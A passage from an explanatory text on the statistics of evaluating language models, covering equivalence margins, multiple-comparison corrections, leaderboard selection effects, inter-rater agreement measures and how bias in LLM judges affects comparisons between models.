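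Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, a smaller version that is cheaper to run, performs as well as the original. None had stated a numerical margin in advance. In Singh's experiment, two compressed versions of one model scored 0.58 percentage points apart on 1,000 mathematics questions, although on 17.7 per cent of the questions one version was right and the other wrong. Singh calculates that, if there is no true difference, 2,730 questions would give an 80 per cent chance (the test's power) of showing equivalence within two points. This number of questions is too low, because the result has to pass two one-sided tests and the formula accounts for the risk of failure on only one. With 2,730 questions the power is about 60 per cent, and 80 per cent would take about 3,780.

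A gap can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, compares each model's scores in the two languages. Four of 12 models showed a significant difference, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 percentage points, and the margin for a negligible difference was 10 points. That margin matches the benchmark's tolerance for puzzle difficulty. A buyer who cares about a five-point difference would need a narrower margin.

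*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) uses an equivalence margin of 0.25 on a five-point rating scale, much like the one for A and B. The 90 per cent interval for the difference between two audio systems was 0.002 to 0.229. The interval lies inside the margin, so the systems count as equivalent, even though it narrowly excludes zero.

### Many comparisons

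The 5 per cent error rate applies to a single comparison. Ten models form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, an evaluator who tested every pair would expect about two false differences (45 × 0.05 = 2.25). At least one would appear in more than half of such evaluations. The same problem of multiple comparisons arises when someone compares two models on dozens of criteria and reports only the few differences that reach significance.

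The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons. Ten models make 45 pairs, so a gap has to be at least about 3.3 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to be significant. If A and B were two of those ten models, their gap would have to be at least about 0.39, and 0.3 would not be enough. Bonferroni's method can miss real differences that other corrections would detect, but all of them require the evaluator to disclose how many comparisons there were.

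In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied a correction of this kind to a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. Nine models form 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after the correction.

### The best of many variants

Selective reporting inflates a score even if nobody tests a hypothesis. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good variants of a model and publishes only the best result. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high. With a standard error of 0.11, this adds about 0.17 points, more than half the gap between A and B. If the variants answer the same tasks and their scores correlate at 0.4, some of the error is common to all of them and the inflation falls to about 0.13. Testing the best-scoring variant on new tasks would remove the inflation.

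Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They found that some developers could test several private variants and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, before its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google.

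They also entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, subject to capacity. It also rejected a simulation that Singh and colleagues had used to show the effect of private testing, because they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. That objection is sound. Singh and colleagues' paper also gives conflicting figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

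LMArena added that the two identical entries had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference in their scores could be due to chance. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who picks the highest-scoring variant benefits from chance differences. The identical entries had standard errors of about 11 points. With errors that large, the best-scoring of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high on average. More votes would reduce the inflation. Adding as many new votes as there were early ones, and keeping both in the total, would roughly halve it. LMArena promised that when a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

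In an earlier response, LMArena said that it published only the score of the model that a developer released. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this missed the main point, because developers could still choose which model to release based on the scores. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, as updated in September 2025, restricts the leaderboard to generally available models, which doesn't prevent that choice either. Some of the gain from choosing is real, since the winning variant may be better than the others. Without the rejected variants' scores, readers can't tell how much of the gain is luck.

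### Errors that more tasks cannot remove

Standard errors calculated from a sample of tasks describe how much the gap would vary with other tasks, given the same judge, rubric and test set-up. They do not account for an error that favours A on every task. Anand estimated that the smallest difference one LLM judge could detect on a 0-to-5 scale ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points across four sets of tasks, partly because judges are biased towards particular models. Adding more tasks does not reduce that bias. The paired interval of 0.06 to 0.54 is evidence that this judge, using this rubric, would score A higher than B on other tasks of the same kind, but the lead could still come from the judge or the test.

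## Do the people or models that score the answers agree?

The evaluator in the invented example ran one judge once, so nobody can tell whether another rater would have given the same 200 scores. To find out, the evaluator needs a second rater and a measure of inter-rater agreement, which is how consistently different raters give the same output the same score. The simplest measure is the percentage of outputs on which the raters agree, but this can be high even when they agree little more often than they would by chance.

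### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters mark 100 outputs as pass or fail and give the same verdict on 90 of them. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares this figure with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of answers on which the raters agree. Pe is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each rater kept the same pass rate but assigned passes at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on every answer and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

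If both raters pass 90 of the 100 outputs, they would agree on 82 per cent by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If both pass 50, chance agreement is only 50 per cent, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80. Kappa is lower in the first case because the raters agree less about which outputs fail. When they pass 90 each, they fail ten each, but only five of those failures are the same outputs. When they pass 50 each, 45 of the 50 failures are the same.

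With a more lopsided split, 90 per cent agreement can be worse than chance. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of a label that both raters use 95 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is then 90.5 per cent, so 90 per cent agreement gives a slightly negative kappa.

Kappa depends on the share of outputs that are good as well as on the raters' accuracy. Suppose each of two raters judges 95 per cent of outputs correctly, whether the outputs are good or bad, and their mistakes are independent. If half the outputs are good, kappa is 0.81. If 95 per cent are good, it drops to 0.45, although the raters are just as accurate. A reader who sees only a low kappa can't tell poor raters from a set of outputs with few failures, so evaluators should publish the raw agreement and the pass rates alongside kappa.

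### Ordered scales and larger panels

Kappa in this form treats all disagreements alike, however far apart the scores are. Weighted kappa allows for the distance between them:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement here is the average distance between the two raters' scores. The evaluator chooses how to measure distance, usually as the difference in points or its square.

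Suppose a second judge scores the answers in the invented example. Both judges spread their scores evenly over the six values and agree exactly on 60 per cent of the answers. If they are one point apart on the rest, ordinary kappa is 0.52 and weighted kappa with squared distances is 0.93. If they are three points apart on the rest, ordinary kappa is still 0.52, but weighted kappa falls to 0.38. Using plain differences instead of squared ones lowers weighted kappa in the one-point case from 0.93 to 0.79, so a report has to state which the evaluator used.

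Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as weighted kappa, and the evaluator again picks a distance that suits the scale. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. Alpha estimates chance disagreement from all the raters' scores pooled together, while kappa uses each rater's score distribution separately. The two statistics are often close. For the two pass-or-fail cases above, alpha is 0.45 and 0.80.

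The intraclass correlation suits scores on a continuous scale, such as success rates. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between outputs:

ICC = output variance / (output variance + rater variance + error variance)

Rater variance comes from stable differences in severity, such as one rater scoring everything lower than another. The intraclass correlation measures absolute agreement when it includes this variance and consistency when it leaves it out. If a second judge gave every answer exactly one point less than the first, consistency would be perfect, but absolute agreement would be about 0.71 for scores with a standard deviation of 1.1. An evaluator who applies a pass mark needs absolute agreement. Consistency may be enough for ranking models when every rater scores every output.

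Caban matches the coefficients to rating designs roughly as follows. Fleiss' kappa, in the fourth row, extends kappa to larger groups of raters.

| Rating design | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two fixed raters, categories such as pass or fail | Cohen's kappa |
| Two fixed raters, ordered scale such as 0 to 5 | Weighted kappa, or alpha with an ordinal distance |
| Two fixed raters, continuous scores | Intraclass correlation for absolute agreement |
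| Three or more raters, same number per output, categories | Fleiss' kappa |
| Three or more raters, same number per output, ordered or continuous scores | Alpha with a matching distance |
| Missing ratings, or a varying number of raters per output | Alpha |

### Where the cut-offs come from

Evaluators usually interpret a coefficient with one of two scales. The statisticians Landis and Koch proposed one of them in 1977. It labels values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions arbitrary. Caban adds that the scale was meant for human raters in behavioural research and has no special authority when the judges are LLMs.

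Krippendorff's cut-offs come from content analysis, in which researchers sort texts such as news articles into categories. He advised them to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80. Caban proposes similar cut-offs for AI evaluation, with 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety and fairness scores, and 0.80 where a score decides whether a system is deployed. It makes sense to require more agreement when more is at stake, but the exact numbers are conventions.

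The same value can be interpreted differently on the two scales. An agreement of 0.75 is "substantial" for Landis and Koch but supports only tentative conclusions for Krippendorff. One paper that Caban reviewed called an alpha of 0.585 "decent", which is not a term on either scale. On Landis and Koch's scale, agreement between the two raters who were each right 95 per cent of the time would fall from "almost perfect" to "moderate" merely because the outputs improved.

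No cut-off can show that a score is valid, since two copies of the word-counting judge from the first section would clear them all.

### Strict and generous raters

Two studies of L2-Bench show how much the choice of statistic matters. The benchmark tests how well language models help with second-language teaching, for example by planning a 45-minute lesson. Its rubrics consist of separate pass-or-fail criteria worth different numbers of points.

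*Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 39 postgraduates rated the benchmark's rubric rather than a model. Only eight of them had taught before. For 325 tasks, they rated from 1 to 5 whether the criteria could be used to tell good responses from poor ones. Their agreement was no better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha = −0.01). Alpha was negative for eight of the 12 teaching skills in the benchmark, and the highest value for any skill was 0.10.

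The same ratings had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.95, which is usually considered excellent. Cronbach's alpha, unrelated to Krippendorff's despite the name, measures internal consistency across items:

Cronbach's α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of total scores)

Here k is the number of items. In the pilot the items were tasks, and each total belonged to a rater.

Stable differences in raters' severity can produce both results at once. If one rater gives every task a 3, another a 4 and a third a 5, the scores on all the tasks rise together perfectly from rater to rater, so Cronbach's alpha is 1. But the three raters disagree about every task, so Krippendorff's alpha is about −0.5. The scores differ only because some raters are more generous than others, so they can't be used to tell which tasks have better criteria.

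Edgell and colleagues interpret the Cronbach's alpha of 0.95 as early evidence that the tasks measure one coherent concept, which the students judged by different standards. It's plausible that the students used different standards, but the 0.95 doesn't show that the tasks measure one concept, because differences in the students' generosity alone could have produced it. The number of tasks also inflates it. With about 250 tasks that had three or more ratings, an average correlation of only 0.07 between tasks is enough to produce 0.95. Edgell and colleagues warn that filling in missing ratings with averages may also have raised Cronbach's alpha, and that Krippendorff's alpha may be too low because most ratings were 4s and 5s.

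The follow-up study, *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, July 2026), directly measured how strict the raters were. 221 practitioners from 45 countries, most with more than ten years' experience in education, gave 1,447 ratings of 474 tasks. Stable differences between raters accounted for 27 per cent of the variance in ratings of how authentic the tasks were and 33 per cent in ratings of the criteria. A rater one standard deviation stricter than average would score the criteria about 0.4 points lower on the five-point scale.

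Edgell and colleagues take the remaining 67 to 73 per cent as evidence that the practitioners were responding to the same differences in quality. This doesn't follow, because their statistical model has a term for raters but none for tasks. The remainder therefore combines real differences between tasks with random error, and it would be just as large if it were all random error. Cronbach's alpha was also much lower this time, at 0.53 for authenticity and 0.61 for the criteria. Edgell and colleagues also state that constant differences between raters don't affect alpha, but they do when the tasks are the items, as in the formula above and the example of the three imaginary raters.

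Some practitioners also used the rubrics to score responses. They gave the same pass-or-fail verdict 89.8 per cent of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.362. Both figures would be explained if about 91 per cent of the verdicts were passes, because raters would then agree 84 per cent of the time by chance. The 89.8 per cent is therefore weaker evidence of a shared standard than Edgell and colleagues suggest.

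The benchmark's LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached a kappa of 0.746 against the practitioners' majority verdict, though an appendix attributes the same value to DeepSeek V3.2. As the paper acknowledges, agreement with a majority verdict tends to be higher than agreement between two individuals, because a majority verdict averages out individual quirks. The judge's kappa therefore doesn't mean that it was more reliable than the practitioners.

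### Judges that disagree with themselves

An LLM judge can also give the same answer different scores on different runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested three judges with publicly available weights, running each three times with identical prompts and settings. On SummaC, a collection of summaries, the judges decided whether each summary was factually consistent with its source. On MT-Bench, they read two chatbots' conversations and chose the better one or declared a tie. Self-agreement in the figures below is Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs. Accuracy is how often a judge matched the human labels on SummaC, averaged so that consistent and inconsistent summaries count equally as groups.

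| Judge | Self-agreement, SummaC | Self-agreement, MT-Bench | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

None of the judges reached 0.80 on either task. Even the most stable, Qwen3, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3 per cent of the MT-Bench conversations. Self-agreement also varied with the criterion. On another set of summaries, scored from 1 to 5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 were fairly stable when rating coherence but very unstable when rating fluency.

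Caban objects to using agreement coefficients on repeated runs of one model, because there is no second rater. The objection is fair if the result is called inter-rater agreement. The calculation still makes sense, because alpha pools all the ratings regardless of who gave them, but it measures only how repeatable one judge's ratings are.

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off random sampling hurts a judge's accuracy, but the losses were only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no larger than the typical variation between runs. Their case for a majority vote is stronger, because voting raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points for all three judges.

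These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and the study included no proprietary models, so the figures may not hold for newer or proprietary ones. Agreement probably also depends on the kind of question. When Caban had three LLMs identify which agreement statistic a paper reported, each gave the same answer across five runs at least 95 per cent of the time. That answer is printed in the paper, whereas a judge that scores fluency also has to supply the standard for it.

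### Judges that disagree with one another

A judge that always gives the same answer the same score may still disagree with other judges. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, gave seven models from different developers the same 1,946 transcripts of managers answering analysts' questions about their company's earnings. The models scored each transcript on 13 measures, including sentiment, clarity and political risk. All seven received the same definitions, scales and instructions, with the temperature set to zero. The models did the same job as an LLM judge, although the transcripts were not AI outputs.

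On average, two models' rankings of the transcripts correlated at 0.52. The figure was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.32 for integrity. Boustanifar and Mansouri also divided the variance in scores into three parts. Differences between transcripts that the models agreed on accounted for 34 per cent, some models scoring everything higher than others for 33 per cent, and models differing over particular transcripts for 32 per cent. The intraclass correlation was therefore about 0.34 for absolute agreement and about 0.52 for consistency.

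Averaging the scores from all seven models helped more with rankings than with score levels. The averaged rankings met Boustanifar and Mansouri's reliability threshold of 0.80 on ten of the 13 measures, but the averaged score levels met it on only five. Newer and more capable models disagreed less, though a substantial gap remained.

The models did not agree more when they reported higher confidence. When both models in a pair were at or above their own usual confidence, the average correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.48. Agreement among models also did not guarantee agreement with another method. Their average sentiment score correlated at only 0.29 with an established measure that counts positive and negative words, and neither method is known to be right.

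### Why raters disagree

Raters may disagree because they were careless or poorly prepared, because the criteria were vague, or because more than one rating was defensible. A low agreement coefficient does not distinguish between these causes, and each calls for a different response.

Careless raters can often be identified by behaviour that has little to do with the quality of the outputs, such as finishing too quickly, giving everything the same score, or changing their verdict when they see the same output again. In the second L2-Bench study, Edgell and colleagues removed 20 of 241 participants, mainly because of how fast they had worked and how often they had taken screenshots of the tasks. Rules like these are safer than removing raters who differ from the majority, which would automatically raise agreement and might remove the one rater who had noticed a mistake.

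Raters who are trying but apply the scale differently need training. They can study sample outputs for each score, rate a practice set and discuss the results. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a study of summaries in which expert raters' kappa rose from 0.413 in a first round to 0.713 in a second. Such a rise can mean that the raters understood the task better, or only that they moved towards one another's scores. Having them score new outputs separately would help show whether they had learned a common standard. An evaluator can't train an LLM judge in the same way without changing the model, but can add worked examples to its instructions and average several runs.

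Training does not always produce agreement, however. The students in the L2-Bench pilot had five hours of training, including practice tasks and discussions of scoring standards, and still agreed no better than chance. They had to decide whether a set of criteria could distinguish good responses from poor ones, which left a great deal to personal judgement.

When criteria are vague, careful raters can each be consistent and still interpret them differently. Boustanifar and Mansouri found an example in an earnings call where managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model scored the call's political risk at 0.75, citing the tariffs. Alibaba's model, Qwen, also mentioned the tariffs but gave a score of zero because it did not classify them as a political risk. More runs would not resolve this disagreement, so the rubric should state whether tariffs count.

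L2-Bench's criteria vary in clarity. Most teachers could check in the same way whether a response "creates a complete 45-minute lesson plan", but two teachers could easily disagree about what another criterion, appropriateness for the learning context, requires. Vague wording may help explain why practitioners found that the benchmark's own reference answers met only 80.9 per cent of the criteria, although its developers had designed them to earn full marks. Edgell and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the complexity of teaching, but faulty reference answers or unclear criteria would also lower the score.

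To test whether the wording of the criteria causes disagreement, an evaluator can rewrite the criteria on which raters disagree most and have new raters score the same outputs with each version. If raters using the new version agree more, the old wording caused some of the disagreement. But the new criteria can also miss part of what the old ones were meant to measure. For example, replacing "explains the idea clearly" with "gives at least two examples" would make scoring easier but might leave out most of what makes an explanation clear.

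An explicit rule also fails if the rater cannot carry it out. Boustanifar and Mansouri asked the models to count specific details in each transcript, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the total number of words. The prompt defined the categories and the calculation, yet this measure had the lowest agreement of the 13, with an average correlation of 0.23. The median count of details ranged from 12 for one model to 100 for another. Some models put the total number of words at about a tenth of the true figure, and one put it at more than twice that figure. Replacing the models' word totals with the correct ones raised the average correlation to 0.47. An ordinary program can count words exactly, so the language models did not need to do that step.

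Careful raters with clear criteria sometimes still disagree because more than one rating is defensible. Researchers call this rating indeterminacy. In the invented example, an answer might reach the right conclusion but skip a step that a specialist would find obvious. One rater gives it a 4 with a specialist reader in mind, and another gives it a 3 because a beginner would be lost. The rubric can settle this disagreement by naming the intended reader, but if the answer has to serve both kinds of reader, both scores are defensible.

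Edgell and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement in L2-Bench is of this kind, because experienced teachers follow different approaches. This is plausible, but low agreement alone isn't enough to show it, since vague criteria and random error also lower agreement. Asking raters to rescore some outputs weeks later and explain their scores would give better evidence. If they give the same scores as before, agree on what the criterion means and find one another's reasons sensible, the disagreement is probably legitimate.

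In that case the evaluator should report the spread of ratings instead of trying to eliminate it. "Six of ten teachers would use this lesson plan" is more informative than the majority verdict, "pass", which would be the same if all ten had approved. Raters can also mark every score they consider reasonable, which distinguishes a firm 3 from a choice between 3 and 4. Where groups of raters differ, the evaluator should report their results separately. In the study of summaries, Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated an alpha of about 0.5 among crowd workers and between 0.40 and 0.80 among experts, depending on which quality of the summaries they were rating. Alpha between the two groups never exceeded 0.25, so an average over everyone would describe neither group well.

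Disagreement among LLM judges is a poor substitute for this kind of disagreement among people. Boustanifar and Mansouri checked whether transcripts that models disagreed on were followed by more disagreement among financial analysts or by unusual trading. They found no significant relationship with any of the outcomes they tested.

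## Can raters who disagree still tell two models apart?

Raters who often disagree about individual answers can still rank two models correctly. Mistakes that affect both models equally do not change their order, and averaging over many answers removes much of the random error. But collecting more answers does not remove mistakes that favour one model. An agreement coefficient does not distinguish these kinds of mistake, because it measures how often raters differ, not which model gains when they do.

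### How scoring errors change a gap

The arithmetic is simplest for pass-or-fail scoring. Suppose a model truly succeeds on a share p of the tasks. The judge wrongly fails a share f of its good answers and wrongly passes a share g of its bad ones. The model's observed pass rate is made up of the good answers that the judge passes and the bad answers that it also passes:

observed rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

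*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with f = 0.1 and g = 0.3. This judge overrates any model with a true success rate below 75 per cent and underrates any model above that. A model that truly succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks would score 72 per cent, and one that succeeds on 60 per cent would score 66 per cent.

Both scores are wrong, but the order is right. If f and g are the same for A and B, subtracting one observed rate from the other leaves

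observed gap = (pA − pB)(1 − f − g)

With this judge the factor in the second bracket is 0.6, so a true gap of ten points shrinks to six. The order can only reverse if f and g add up to more than 1, meaning the judge passes bad answers more often than good ones. The main problem is a loss of precision, because sampling error does not shrink along with the gap. The evaluator therefore needs roughly 2.8 times as many tasks (1/0.6²) to detect the gap.

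Raters whose agreement is very poor can still rank two models correctly. Suppose 60 per cent of the answers are good, and two raters each independently misjudge a quarter of the good answers and a quarter of the bad ones. They agree on only 62.5 per cent of answers, and their kappa is about 0.24. Either rater would measure only half the true gap between two models, but with enough tasks would still rank the better one first.

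The result changes when f or g differs between the models. Suppose A and B truly succeed on 60 per cent of tasks. The judge never fails a good answer, but it passes 5 per cent of B's bad answers and 25 per cent of A's, perhaps because A's mistakes are better written. B's observed rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 62 per cent, and A's is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70 per cent. The difference in scoring error creates an eight-point gap between two equally successful models.

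This judge is right about 94 per cent of the answers, which would look excellent in a validation study that pooled the two models. A second judge with the same bias towards good writing would agree with it closely. On 1,000 tasks, the false gap would be almost four standard errors wide, and adding tasks would make it look more certain.

The general formula has one part for the true gap and two for differential error:

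observed gap = (pA − pB)(1 − fB − gB) + (1 − pA)(gA − gB) − pA(fA − fB)

If a judge wrongly passes a larger share of one model's bad answers than of the other's, the comparison is skewed in proportion to how many answers are bad, so the error is largest on hard tests. Wrongly failing a larger share of one model's good answers skews the comparison most on easy tests, because that error grows in proportion to how many answers are good.

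*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found differences of this kind in real data. The study compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key that the judges can be checked against. On the mathematics questions, the models' true accuracies were 0.3 percentage points apart. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put them 4.6 points apart in the opposite direction.

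Fiedler also calculated 1 − f − g separately for each model being judged. With Mistral Large as the judge, it was 0.40 for Gemma's mathematics answers and 0.52 for Qwen's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In biology it was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also had trouble telling them apart (0.18, against 0.53 for Qwen).

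An evaluator who knows f and g can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (observed rate − g) / (1 − f − g)

Lee and colleagues estimate the two error rates from answers that people have also labelled. The correction helps a comparison only if the evaluator estimates the rates separately for each model. In the invented case of two equal models, pooling their answers would give a single g of 0.15. The corrected rates would be about 65 per cent for A and 55 for B, which would widen the false gap from eight points to more than nine. Separate rates would give 60 per cent for both. Fiedler found a real case in biology, where a correction with shared error rates put the worse model ahead with high confidence.

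Separate correction takes many human labels. In one example from Lee and colleagues, an evaluator needs about 200 labelled answers to get a confidence interval less than ten points wide, even if the judge has scored an unlimited number of test answers. With very few labels, the correction can give impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimated one error rate from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

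### Noisy labels and stable rankings

In *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026), two LLM judges often disagreed about individual answers but largely agreed on how the models ranked. Twenty-two models each answered 47 clinical questions on women's health three times. The judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored each answer on 23 criteria, and the total determined whether it was labelled correct, partially correct or incorrect. They gave the same label only 51.6 per cent of the time (kappa 0.238), but their rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.916. Maurya and colleagues conclude that individual judgments are noisy but the benchmark is stable for comparing systems.

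That conclusion holds for models that are far apart. The 22 averages range from 35 to 72 per cent, and almost any competent judge would tell the top models from the bottom ones. A range this wide produces a high rank correlation even when judges disagree about models with similar averages. The averages have a standard deviation of 11.5 points. If the 0.916 were an ordinary correlation, each judge's averages would contain a judge-specific error of about 3.3 points, and two models would have to be about nine points apart for the gap to clearly exceed that error. The models in second to fifth place are within 3.5 points of one another.

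A high rank correlation can also hide a strong bias towards one model. If one judge moved a single model from twelfth place to first and left the other 21 in order, its ranking would still correlate at 0.925 with the original. WHBench's published ranking uses Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores, and its top two models are Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself. Both may well deserve their places, but the overall correlation between the two judges can't show whether they do. GPT-5.4's scores for the same two models would help.

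Averaging worked less well in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), a study of 25 models from 17 developers. People rated samples of the models' answers on five traits, including verbosity and guardedness (a tendency to refuse or be cautious). Raters agreed little on individual answers, with intraclass correlations between 0.18 and 0.43. The models' averages were based on a median of 37 ratings each, but the reliability of these averages was still only 0.31 to 0.62. At 0.31, more than two thirds of the variation among the models' averages is noise. Averaging gives a stable order only when the differences between models are large compared with the remaining noise, and here they often were not.

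Contreras also had three LLM judges rate the answers. The models' average ratings from people and from the LLM judges correlated at 0.51 across the five traits, and correcting for noise in the human averages would raise this to about 0.77. The two sets of ratings therefore show many of the same differences between models, though not all.

A bias that judges share is harder to detect than disagreement between them. Contreras found that the LLM judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words a model wrote, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings, and interpreted this as a sign that the LLM judges were biased. But the averaged human ratings of verbosity had a reliability of only 0.31. Correcting for that would raise the human correlation to about 0.79, so noise in the human ratings could explain most of the difference.

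Each model had also filled in a questionnaire about its own behaviour. For another trait, responsiveness, these self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same answers. Controlling for length and formatting did not remove the link. One explanation is that the judges and models apply a similar standard for a good assistant, which people only partly share. Contreras calls this suggestive rather than established, given 25 models and a p-value of 0.04. If it is right, three LLM judges could agree on a difference between two models that people would not recognise.

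### Why more tasks do not remove a judge's leanings

Generalizability theory splits the variance in scores by source, so an evaluator can work out which errors averaging will reduce. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972, mainly for educational tests. Anand applies it to LLM judges, treating the model as the thing to measure and the tasks and judges as sources of error.

The table lists the sources of variation when the same judges score two models on the same tasks.

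| Source of variation | Example | Effect on the gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Task 12 is hard for every model | Cancels |
| Judge | One judge gives every answer a point less | Cancels |
| Task by judge | One judge is strict about task 12 only | Cancels |
| Model by task | A happens to be good at the subject of task 12 | Shrinks with more tasks |
| Model by judge | One judge likes A's style on every task | Shrinks only with more judges |
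| Model by task by judge | One judge misreads A's answer to task 12 | Shrinks with more tasks or judges |
| Repeated scoring | A judge gives the same answer a 3, then a 4 | Shrinks with more tasks, judges or runs |

Low agreement on single answers can come from any of the sources that involve a judge or a rerun, including judge severity, which cancels in the comparison. That is how raters can disagree often and still tell two models apart. The errors that do not cancel add up as follows, with ni tasks, nj judges and nr runs:

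error variance = model-by-task/ni + model-by-judge/nj + model-by-task-by-judge/(ni × nj) + rerun/(ni × nj × nr)

Here each name stands for the variance from that source. Both models' scores contain error, so the gap between them must exceed 1.96 × √(2 × error variance) to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

Adding tasks shrinks every term except the model-by-judge interaction. A judge who likes A's writing style will favor A on every new task, so the error doesn't average out. Only adding judges with different preferences can balance it out.

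If the model-by-judge variance in the invented example is 0.02, a judge would typically lean about 0.14 points towards or against any particular model. Even with unlimited tasks, a single judge could not resolve a gap smaller than 1.96 × √(2 × 0.02), or 0.39 points, which is more than A's lead of 0.3.

With the actual 100 tasks, the evaluator also has to include the sampling error. The paired standard error was 0.12, which adds 0.12² = 0.0144 to the variance of the gap, for a total of 0.0144 + 0.04 = 0.0544. The 95 per cent interval, which was 0.06 to 0.54, widens to −0.16 to 0.76. It now covers how another judge of the same kind might score A and B, whereas the earlier interval covered only how this judge would score them on other tasks.

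Adding judges narrows the interval again. If the 0.0144 stays the same, the smallest resolvable gap with nj judges is 1.96 × √(0.0144 + 0.04/nj). This is 0.31 with four judges and 0.29 with five, so the evaluator needs five to resolve a gap of 0.3. Some of the 0.0144 probably comes from judges' errors on single tasks, which extra judges would also reduce, so three or four might be enough.

These are thresholds for significance. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.3 would take more tasks as well.

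An evaluator with only one judge cannot estimate the 0.02, because A's extra points look the same in the data whether A earned them or the judge favours A. For the same reason, resampling the tasks to get a confidence interval does not reveal the problem. Anand found that this common procedure understated the margin of error for a single judge by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

### How large the leanings are

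Anand measured the variances with nine judges, who scored every answer three times on a 0 to 5 scale under one general rubric. The answers came from 14 models, each with three prompt settings. The tasks came from three public benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a new set chosen because models score differently on it.

The choice of judges greatly affects the results. The nine judges include one that is deliberately weak, one that is outdated, and one that is a copy of another judge, accessed through a different provider. Anand considers the other six, all current models, more representative of what an evaluator would use today.

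The table gives results for both panels. The detectable gap is for one judge, one run and 30 tasks. Reliability is the share of the variance in models' average scores that reflects differences between models rather than error. Its ceiling is the value it would approach with one judge and unlimited tasks. The last two columns show how many judges are needed to reach a reliability of 0.8 with 30 tasks and three runs.

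| Task set | Smallest detectable gap, nine judges | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed, panel of nine | Judges needed, panel of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Tasks chosen to separate models | 1.24 | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

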